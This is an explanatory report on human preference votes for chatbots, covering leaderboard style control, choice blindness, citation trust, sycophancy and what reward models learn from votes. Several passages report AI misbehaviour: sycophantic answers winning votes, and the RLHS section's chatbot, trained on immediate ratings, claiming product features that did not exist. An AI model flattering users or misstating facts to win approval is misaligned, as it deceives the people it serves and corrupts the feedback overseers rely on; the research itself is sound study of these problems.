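Surge AI compares Arena to rating doctors by a vote of internet users who have listened to them for two seconds. Patients have good reason to want a doctor who explains things clearly and kindly, and they can judge that for themselves, but they are much less able to judge the diagnosis. The comparison suggests testing the case for style by asking whether readers would still want a stylistic feature if they knew everything about the answer.

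Readability passes this test. A cook who learns that a recipe has too little milk will want the amount corrected but will still want the ingredients in a list. The list makes the recipe easier to use while cooking, whether or not it also signals a careful writer.

A warm tone is part of a good answer when the user wants it. For LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the Arena team used a language model to label the tone of chatbots' answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a lead of 100 Arena points. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The team suspects that many users who preferred the negative answers had typed prompts such as "Roast me", in which case a sarcastic chatbot was following instructions. The win rates do not show how many users wanted the positive tone, and the team acknowledges that positive answers may also have been better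 in other ways.

Readers value a confident tone largely because it suggests that the writer knows the answer, so they would stop valuing it if they learned that the writer was guessing. In HUMAINE, appropriately hedged answers were slightly less likely to win, with an odds ratio of 0.91, or a 48% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. An answer can recommend one option and still state its main doubt, which weakens the defense that these voters wanted a recommendation, as people often do, and that a hedged answer may not give one.

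The HUMAINE figure is weak evidence on this point because a language model decided which hedging was appropriate without checking the facts. Better evidence comes from Hosking and colleagues' experiment, in which crowd workers caught the smallest share of factual errors when the answers sounded confident.

Flattery is harder to classify. Some people enjoy praise without taking it seriously, and a chatbot that praises them gives them what they want. But someone who asks whether a business plan is sound needs an honest opinion, and praise for a bad plan could cost them money. In HUMAINE, flattery was almost unrelated to achieving the user's goal, with a correlation of 0.04, and it won just as many extra votes after Prolific adjusted for goal achievement. Those extra votes are therefore almost no evidence of whether an answer helped, even if the voters enjoyed reading it.

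## Do raters choose style knowingly?

Suppose the rater who chose the friendly pancake recipe learns that it is 30 ml short of milk and chooses again. If the rater switches, the first vote was a mistake; otherwise it was a preference. People who see presentation as part of quality and people who worry about missed errors disagree about how many raters would keep their choice.

It is hard to test whether raters choose style knowingly, because people can also change their minds for bad reasons. GPT-4's explanations made MT-Bench raters willing to switch in 34% of cases, but a fluent explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), language models wrote arguments for and against answers to questions, and these arguments changed how plausible people found those answers. A good experiment would tell some raters about a real error and others about an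 invented one, then compare how many switched. Researchers have run only parts of this experiment so far.

### Choice blindness

Asking raters why they chose an answer may not reveal their real reasons, because people can defend choices they never made, an effect called choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between two photographs of faces, and researchers then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

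Wu (2026) repeated the trick with chatbot answers in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short answers and explained ten of their choices. For each explanation, a new page showed a single answer, presented as the one they had selected. For four of the 20 pairs, it was actually the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

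| Explanation after a swap | Share of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Describes the answer originally chosen | 34.5% | Praises details that only the original contained |
| Describes the swapped answer | 21% | Praises a list of steps that only the swapped answer contained |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

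Participants clearly defended an answer they had rejected in about a fifth of the swaps. One had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer's title "morning star" comes from the planet Venus. When the page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". In another third, people described the answer they had actually picked, perhaps because they did not reread the page. Some also noticed the swap and kept quiet. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterward, although the questions may have prompted them.

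The experiment gives good reason to distrust explanations that raters write after voting. It does not show whether participants had chosen for style, or whether they would have kept their choices after learning of an error, because Wu never asked them to choose again. Many of the choices may have been close. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference labels from Anthropic, and participants matched its labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two raters would agree that often if each independently picked the more popular answer about two-thirds of the time. People may forget a weak preference more easily than a strong one, so the 9% could be higher when one answer is correct and the other is obviously wrong. It could also be higher for professional raters, or if both answers stayed visible.

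Wu also measured how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate, by reversing a random share of the HH-RLHF labels before training. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion, it took 32.6%. Accuracy hardly changed. The smaller model picked the preferred answer 0.9 percentage points less often with 10% of labels reversed and 4.5 points less often with 30% reversed, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

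The Bradley-Terry formula predicts the shrinking gap, which makes it less worrying. If 90% of raters prefer answer A, reversing 16.3% of the labels at random leaves 77% for A. A still wins, but the gap in log-odds falls from 2.20 to 1.21. Errors that cluster on difficult comparisons do more harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, the smaller model's preference changed on 40% of test pairs, about twice as many as with random reversals.

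These results don't measure how many real labels are wrong. The swaps in the human experiment came after participants had voted and changed no labels, so the 91% of swaps that drew no objection is not an error rate. Disagreement with the existing labels doesn't give an error rate either, because tastes differ.

### Citations that readers do not check

Citations are useful for this question because few people would want one they knew was irrelevant. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on chatbots that can search the web. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations. For roughly 800 conversations, the researchers used language models to check whether each cited page supported its claim, and added the resulting counts to the Bradley-Terry model.

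Voters apparently gave almost as much credit for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. On the study's normalized scale, a one-unit advantage in either would raise a response's win rate from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

The votes don't prove that the irrelevant citations themselves won support, because an answer with more of them may also make more claims, and voters may have liked the extra information. Even after adjusting for the number of citations, Miroyan and colleagues found that voters slightly favored answers citing technology sites, blogs and social media, and slightly disfavored those citing Wikipedia. They suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad, or too out of date for questions about recent events. Voters may have looked at which site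 a link led to without checking what the page said.

Randomized experiments give better evidence of cause, though they measured trust in single answers rather than choices between two answers. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Reference links raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid.

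Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Some answers had citations taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did. Participants could see a link's address by hovering over it, so they may have noticed that some of the random citations were about unrelated subjects. But they checked citations on just under 10% of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976). They trusted the answers they checked less, perhaps because people were more likely to check answers they already doubted.

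### Agreement that sounds convincing

A rater could vote for a sycophantic answer because they enjoy agreement or because they believe what the answer claims. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran an experiment that helps separate these reasons. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowd workers without internet access then chose between an answer that explained why the user was wrong and one that agreed convincingly, with five workers judging each pair.

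The workers usually preferred the truthful answer to the agreeable one, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. They were judging replies to somebody else, so they weren't being flattered. Lack of knowledge explains the pattern better than a liking for an agreeable tone, which should have had about the same effect however hard the misconception was to spot. This supports the view that votes for the agreeable answer were mistakes. Real chatbots would probably mislead raters less often, because the researchers chose each agreeable answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

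Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF in terms of 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

Agreeing with the user is often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reexamined this question using votes from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, with a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Some of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a preference for answers that correctly agree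 with the user.

Users often seem unaware when a model agrees with them inappropriately. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted sycophantic models more, and thought those models less biased. If they had knowingly preferred flattery, they would have had no reason to think the models less biased.

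### More time, practice and sources

If raters miss errors because they lack time or information, giving them more of both should change their votes. The evidence for time alone is weak. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which contractors reviewed code containing planted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and could run the code. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example and still missed many of the bugs, but nobody tested how they would have done in ten minutes. In Wu and Aji's study, experts did better than the crowd, but they differed from it in education as well as time.

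Seeing sources helped people judge accuracy in at least one careful experiment. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people whether single sentences from the chatbot Gemini were accurate, and compared their answers with high-quality labels. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. People working alone were right 69.3% of the time, while another group, shown web search results and quotations that the fact-checker had selected, was right 73.3% of the time.

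Showing more of the fact-checker's work did not help further. When people saw its reasoning and verdict, they reached 86% accuracy where the verdict was right, compared with 71% for people working alone. But where the verdict was wrong, they did worse than people working alone, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. People who saw only the search results and quotations did not show this loss. But an AI still chose the quotations, and a misleading selection could bias everyone who read it.

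Practice may matter more than either. In a later round with the same pool of raters, people working alone were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. The quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, and showing raters the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered it. Some of the improvement could have come from weaker raters dropping out.

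Jain and colleagues asked people only whether a sentence was accurate, so no one had to choose between a polished answer and a correct one. Their results show that people can find more errors with help, but not whether they would then vote against an attractive answer that contains an error.

### AI-written critiques

A critique can point a rater to a suspected error. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that lists problems in an answer, mainly in code. They ran it on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating.

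The fourfold difference overstates the benefit. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% comes from a separate check without that filter. Some reviewers may also have accepted problems that did not exist. CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did, and longer critiques included more real bugs but also more nonexistent ones. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone, but more than people working without it. They deleted many of its comments and seldom added their own, so they may have stopped looking for problems it had missed. McAleese and colleagues warn that critic models could remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones.

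In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in 35,613 judgments from 416 people. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception and recognizing unsafe plans. One form of help offered three possible answers, each with a short reason. In another, an AI split the task into parts and filled in most of them. The table shows how often the most common answer among three raters was correct.

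| Kind of help | Items | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Three possible answers | Those the AI got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Task split into parts | All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Task split into parts | Those the AI got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because gains on some items offset losses on others. When raters saw three possible answers, their accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points on items the AI got right and fell by 16 on items it got wrong, and the AI was right about two-thirds of the time. Raters often missed the correct answer even when it was on the screen. On a set of questions about deception, when the AI's first choice was wrong but another of its three answers was right, only 11% of the raters who picked from the list chose the right one, even though they could not see the AI's ranking.

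Shi and colleagues caution that they compared groups and did not establish that AI help caused the differences. If it did, AI help replaces some of the raters' scattered mistakes with the AI's own, which a majority vote is less able to correct. Shi and colleagues also found that raters who spent much longer on a task were not consistently more accurate.

### Feedback after the consequences

Raters can also judge advice after seeing how it turns out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 people in an imaginary online shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and questioned a chatbot about three products whose features were hidden. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could return the product, which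 gave the researchers a measure of regret.

Half the participants used a chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation, and the others used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A language model playing the customer gave both kinds of ratings.

| When the training ratings came | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
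| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The chatbots received almost identical first ratings, although one gave much better advice. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating had no detectable relation to how well the purchase met the participant's needs. Its average rating fell by more than a point once participants knew the outcome, and most of the lost satisfaction had depended on a false belief. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to the test in the pancake example, because the same people judged the same conversation before and after learning the truth.

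But the setting made this result likely. The researchers gave participants a requirement that the product either met or failed, so a pleasant conversation could hardly make up for an error. Training on immediate ratings had also taught the first chatbot to claim features that products did not have. Ordinary votes, on answers with smaller mistakes, might change much less.

Judging advice in hindsight can also lead to errors, because good advice can turn out badly through bad luck, and a rater who sees only the result may blame the advice. Simulating outcomes removes the need to wait for real ones, but the simulations are only as good as the model that generates them. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot still has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes, provided the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user.

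A rater could judge the pancake recipe in hindsight by voting after making and eating the pancakes. If they found the pancakes a little thick but still liked the recipe, the missing milk did not matter much to them, whether or not they first noticed it was missing. A leaderboard would have to ask people to come back and vote after using an answer, and those with a complaint might be the most likely to return.

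## Can statistics separate style from substance?

Asking voters to come back after using an answer would be slow, so LMSYS tries to correct the votes Chatbot Arena already has. In August 2024 it introduced style control, which corrects for length and formatting. The method requires only the votes and the answers, so researchers can apply it to old votes as well as new ones.

### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

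In the basic formula, the log-odds that model A beats model B equal the gap between their strengths, b_A − b_B. Style control adds one term for each feature of style:

log-odds that A wins = b_A − b_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z measures how much the two answers differ on one feature, and each γ, called a style coefficient, is the weight of that feature in the votes. LMSYS chose four features: an answer's length in tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes) and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages in its Markdown, the markup chatbots use for formatting. The fitting program estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together. The leaderboard then ranks the models by strength alone, as if the two answers in each pair had the same length and formatting.

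Suppose models A and B are equally good, but voters pick the longer answer 60% of the time, and A writes the longer answer in 80% of battles. A wins 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the votes, and the basic formula puts it 42 points ahead. Style control also considers which answer was longer in each battle. A wins 60% of the battles in which its answer is longer and 40% of the others, so length explains its whole lead, and style control gives the two models equal strengths. If A had written the longer answer every time, these votes could not have separated its strength from the effect of length, though battles against other models might have.

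LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, (A − B)/(A + B). A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalizes the result without explaining how. *RSI Arena* (2026), which applies Arena's method to its own votes, standardizes each feature over all the battles, so one unit is one standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, an answer one unit longer than the other would be almost twice as long, with 65 tokens for every 35.

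### How the 2024 ranking changed

LMSYS fitted the model with all four features, with length alone and with formatting alone.

| Feature | All four features | Length only | Formatting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.267 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | – | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | – | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | – | 0.056 |

When the model includes all four features, one extra unit of length multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28. In an otherwise even contest, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 56%, equivalent to a gain of about 43 Arena points. One unit of any formatting feature adds only 3 to 5 points. Lists appear to matter more when the model leaves out length, probably because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

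Some models changed places by a wide margin.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Five models tied for sixth place in the original ranking, so a large change in rank may overstate the change in score. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the control for formatting than from the control for length, even though length has the larger coefficient. A model's correction also depends on how much its answers differ from its opponents' answers, and Claude 3 Opus probably used much less formatting than its rivals but was closer to them in length.

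LMSYS had wondered why Claude ranked so low "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise", and style control moved the ranking closer to those impressions. This makes the correction more plausible, but the people who formed the impressions may have had their own preferences. A stronger test would compare the rankings with and without style control to how often the models answer correctly.

### Length control for an automatic judge

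Style control adapts an earlier method from AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues added a term for length and calculated the win rate each model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's. As LMSYS describes it, their measure divides the difference in length by its standard deviation, then applies the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at 1. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76 and three become 0.995, so further length soon adds little. Unlike Arena's ratio, this measure treats 520 tokens against 500 the same as 40 against 20, because both differ by 20 tokens.

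*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) later applied Arena's version to Arena-Hard, a test with an LLM judge, and again found that length was the most influential style feature.

### Adding tone and emojis

In April 2025, LMArena extended style control to emojis and to tone, which it labeled on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The coefficient for length barely changed, at 0.238. The coefficients for tone were much smaller, at 0.029 for very positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. Grok-3 fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

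In the raw votes, very positive answers led neutral ones by 100 points. The small tone coefficients suggest that much of this lead came from other differences, such as answer length or model strength. But LMArena does not explain how it scaled the tone labels, so the coefficients can't be compared directly with the 100-point lead. The coefficient for emojis was almost zero (−0.004), which counts against Surge AI's claim that models can climb the leaderboard by adding them.

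### SEAL Showdown and loading time

SEAL Showdown is a similar leaderboard from Scale AI, a data-labeling company. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the company's chat application sometimes offers users a second model's answer beside the one from their current model. Users can skip the comparison before seeing either answer. Otherwise they choose one answer, or say that both are good or both are bad.

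An answer that was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These are raw win rates, so they may partly reflect a tendency of stronger models to write more. Scale AI controls for length, formatting and the time each answer takes to load.

| Model | Original rank | Loading time controlled | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | All controlled |
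|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers on average, and controlling for length lowered their scores the most. Controlling for formatting raised the score of OpenAI's o3, because o3 did not consistently format answers sent through its API. The corrected score is more relevant to someone who uses o3 in an application that adds formatting.

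Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects users took a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But a model that reasons before answering takes longer and may also give a better answer. In Showdown, the "thinking" versions of Claude did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, though not on easy ones. The control for loading time may therefore remove some real differences in quality as well as users' bias toward slow answers.

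### What Arena's default ranking controls for

Style control was optional in 2024 but has been the default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. It adjusts for length, headers, lists and bold text. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which covers July 2025 to October 2026, has no entry that adds tone or emojis. Votes won by a cheerful tone therefore probably still count toward the default ranking.

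Arena does not apply style control to all its rankings. It publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without the correction, but only one version of its web development, image and video rankings. In August 2025, it made the ordinary Bradley-Terry model the default for search again, because style affected votes on search answers differently and the team wanted to study those effects first.

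The default text ranking also corrects for two influences unrelated to formatting. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. Voters in these battles favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the formula for each preference.

Position is easy to correct for because the side of the screen an answer appears on doesn't affect its quality. The advantage a model gets from following other models from the same company is harder to interpret. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that Gemini models did better in later rounds when the earlier replies came from other Gemini models. Voters may like a familiar style, or a model may continue a conversation better when a related model began it.

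### When length accompanies quality

Length can accompany quality without being the reason people vote for an answer. A thorough answer is often longer, and thoroughness can also make it better. The possible causes of a vote are

- thoroughness → length → vote
- thoroughness → quality → vote

Suppose voters do not care about length. Model A's answer is more thorough than model B's, and therefore longer, in 80% of battles, and the more thorough answer wins 60% of the time because it is better. The votes and lengths are the same as in the earlier example, so style control again rates the two models as equal. That result is now wrong, because A's 42-point lead came from quality. No analysis of votes and lengths alone could distinguish the two situations.

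LMSYS acknowledges this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Style control removes only the part of quality that varies with the measured features. If A were more accurate than B in both its short and long answers, the difference would remain in its score.

Some of the apparent effect of length comes from stronger models writing longer answers. Liu (2026), in a personal blog post, used 11 style features to predict the winners of about 98,000 Arena battles. The predictions ranked a randomly chosen winning answer above a randomly chosen losing one 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Liu looked only at battles between models whose overall win rates were within 5 percentage points of each other, the figure fell to 58.5% and the coefficient for word count fell by 76%.

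The 58.5% figure is not far above chance, so it is weak support for Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched. The effect of length may also be larger than the 76% fall suggests, because a weak model with long answers can have the same win rate as a strong model with short ones. In closely matched pairs, the longer answer may therefore often be the worse one. Arena's formula avoids some of these difficulties because it estimates each model's strength along with the effect of style. But it can't show whether a model's longer answers won because of their length or because they were better than its other answers.

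Longer answers are also not always better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, while higher preference scores were associated with worse results on safety-critical criteria. Correcting preference scores for length in a task like this would probably remove little that reflects real quality.

### Styles that the correction misses

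An unmeasured style feature still affects the score, except to the extent that it correlates with a measured one. If confident answers tend to be longer, for example, controlling for length will also remove some of the effect of confidence. A developer could therefore still climb a style-controlled leaderboard by making a model more flattering or self-assured.

Adding more features helps only if they are measured well. Liu's sycophancy score had no detectable relation to winning on Arena, but flattery, as rated by language models for Prolific, did win votes in HUMAINE. The two projects had different voters, but one measure of flattery may also be more accurate than the other.

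Some features are hard to classify as style or substance. *VisionArena* (2024), which applied style control to chats about images, also counted the named people, places and things in each answer to measure how specific it was. A user who asks about a photograph of a bridge may want the bridge's name, so correcting for specificity could remove credit for providing it.

The effect of style also depends on the task. Style control considerably changed VisionArena's ranking for image captions, perhaps because voters had little else to judge by when both captions were reasonable. In *Copilot Arena* (2025), where programmers choose between pieces of code, controlling for length and response time hardly changed which models were in the top, middle and bottom groups. A single style coefficient for a mixture of tasks may correct too much for some and too little for others.

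A statistical correction for style also averages over people with different preferences. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length carried more weight than any other feature in participants' ratings, but the weight varied. About 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, and 7% asked for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter answers more often in other conversations gave length less weight. If voters who want detail mostly use one group of models and voters who want brevity use another, an average correction will be wrong for both groups.

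*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies style control to the French site compar:IA. It describes the corrected score as the preference that remains after accounting for measured presentation, and warns that the score "should not be read as pure skill". This description is more accurate than "substance". People who regard presentation as part of quality can also compare the corrected and uncorrected scores to see how much a model's position depends on length and formatting.

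### Testing length with randomized rewrites

An experiment could test whether length itself wins votes. Researchers would take an answer, write a longer version with the same facts and advice, and randomly choose which version voters compare with a rival answer. Because the choice is random, the length voters see cannot depend on how good the original answer was, so any difference in win rate beyond random error would come from the rewriting.

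Suppose the longer version was one unit longer on Arena's scale and won 52% of the votes against the shorter one. The length coefficient would then be 0.08, or about 14 points, instead of the 43 points that LMSYS estimated. Arena could fix the coefficient at 0.08 and estimate only the models' strengths, so the other 29 points would count toward those strengths. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomized trials of length and formatting, but Arena does not appear to have published one.

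The rewriting would need care, because adding an example or an explanation also adds information, and even repetition can help a reader who missed a point the first time. For example, the long correct answers that Wu and Aji's crowd annotators preferred also had more detail than the short ones. JudgmentBench reversed which answer was longer in some pairs and had annotators judge them again, but it could not separate length from quality either.

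Two experiments with human raters came closer, though neither used chatbot answers. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes a randomized trial at a scientific conference. The researchers chose one review of each of ten papers and lengthened it by hand, taking care not to improve its quality. They assigned each of 458 eligible evaluators to one of the papers and did not tell them that the experiment was about length. The evaluators gave the lengthened reviews higher scores, which is direct evidence that even experienced readers can reward added length that doesn't improve quality.

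*Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success in Social Media* (2019) found the opposite preference. Crowd workers shortened tweets while keeping as much of the meaning as possible, and other workers judged the moderately shortened versions better than the originals on average. People expect a review to be thorough and a tweet to be brief, so the effect of length may depend on what readers think a text is for. They expect some chatbot answers to be thorough and others to be brief, so an experiment would have to cover several kinds of request to produce a useful correction.

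### Why Arena and HUMAINE disagree about length

On Arena, one extra standard deviation of length is associated with a gain of about 43 points, while in HUMAINE one extra standard deviation of verbosity is associated with a loss of about 7. Both estimates adjust for model strength.

The two projects probably measured different things. Arena counts tokens, whereas Prolific had a language model score how verbose the answers were. A detailed 800-word answer may be less verbose than a 100-word answer to a question that needed only 20 words. Comments from HUMAINE's participants, who liked thorough answers but not padding, fit this explanation. Arena's voters may have the same preferences, since a token count includes both useful detail and padding.

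The way people voted may also matter. HUMAINE participants judge whole conversations, so long answers give them much more to read. LMArena found that only about 18% of new Arena prompts in mid-2025 came from conversations with more than one turn. An Arena voter can look at two answers once and vote for the one that seems more complete.

Differences between the participants are a weaker explanation. Arena's volunteers may include more enthusiasts than HUMAINE's paid participants, but the preference for longer answers is not limited to Arena's regular visitors. Wu and Aji's paid crowd workers shared it, as did the users of SEAL Showdown, about 60% of whom took part in three comparisons or fewer.

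The dates of the studies explain even less. LMSYS published its estimate in 2024 and HUMAINE's results run to June 2026, but there is little sign that people grew tired of long answers in between. Arena's coefficient for length was almost the same in April 2025, and LMArena described its style coefficients as fairly stable in data up to July of that year. *RSI Arena* still found a preference for longer and more formatted answers in 2026.

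The effect of length could depend on which models are compared, since newer ones may already write enough. Doubling a 50-word answer may add something the user needs, while doubling a 1,000-word answer may add mostly repetition. Results from SEAL Showdown are some reason to doubt this, because answers with an extra 2,000 tokens won far more often than they lost. However, that figure is not adjusted for the strength of the models.

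The statistical methods seem unlikely to explain the conflict. Petrova and colleagues rank HUMAINE's models with an extended Bradley-Terry model that also estimates differences between groups of participants. Such refinements can change the size of an effect, but they would rarely reverse a clear advantage.

The difference in measurement is therefore the best explanation so far, and it would be easy to test. Prolific could count the tokens in its existing conversations and include the count in its analysis alongside the verbosity score. LMArena has released 140,000 conversations with their votes, so other researchers could score those answers for verbosity the way Prolific does. If the explanation is right, people in both projects should prefer the longer of two equally verbose answers and the less verbose of two equally long ones.

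## What automatic judges and trained models learn from the votes

Voters' preference for long answers affects more than leaderboards, because developers also use preference labels to check LLM judges, test reward models and train chatbots. Researchers often validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with the MT-Bench votes, and RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, includes pairs of MT-Bench answers. A style that voters favor can therefore spread to all three kinds of model.

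### What preference datasets reward

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) searched seven preference datasets for features that raters reward, without choosing the features in advance. The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's in each pair. A small neural network broke these differences down into 32 features per dataset, about four of which applied to a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, so the results mostly concern matters of taste.

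| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes practical steps | +17 |
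| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Raters in most of the datasets liked direct answers and structured formatting, but other preferences conflicted across datasets. For example, Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it. Developers often train one model on several datasets, so they may be training it on contradictory preferences.

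The 19-percentage-point figure for formatting on LMArena probably overstates the effect of formatting itself. It means that the more formatted answer wins about 59.5% of the time, a lead of 67 Arena points. With style control, LMSYS estimated that one unit of any formatting feature adds only 3 to 5 points. Unlike Movva and colleagues, LMSYS adjusted for model strength, so some of the 19-point difference may come from stronger models using more formatting. A reward model can still learn the correlation between formatting and winning, whether or not formatting causes the wins.

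The result for sustainability shows how this can go wrong. The researchers read the examples and found that the answers had brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. Hostility to environmental causes is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of Community Alignment's raters describe themselves as politically center or left. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

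The strongest preference on LMArena was against refusals. In the clearest cases, voters chose a model that complied with a harmful request over one that correctly refused it. These voters probably didn't overlook anything, since a refusal is easy to see. They wanted an answer that a developer may not want to provide.

A reward model trained on the Arena votes picked the right answer to only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. When the researchers reversed the labels on 1,000 of the most relevant pairs, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects. The same kind of correction raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Arena score by 112 points and changed the scores of more than half of the 30 models by at least 50 points. Reversing a label replaces the voter's judgment with the researchers', which is easier to justify when the prompt asks for help breaking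 the law than when it asks for a travel plan.

### Do automatic judges exceed the human preference?

In an early test of LLM judges, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of the list to the top of each answer, which made it longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. The test didn't include human judges, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

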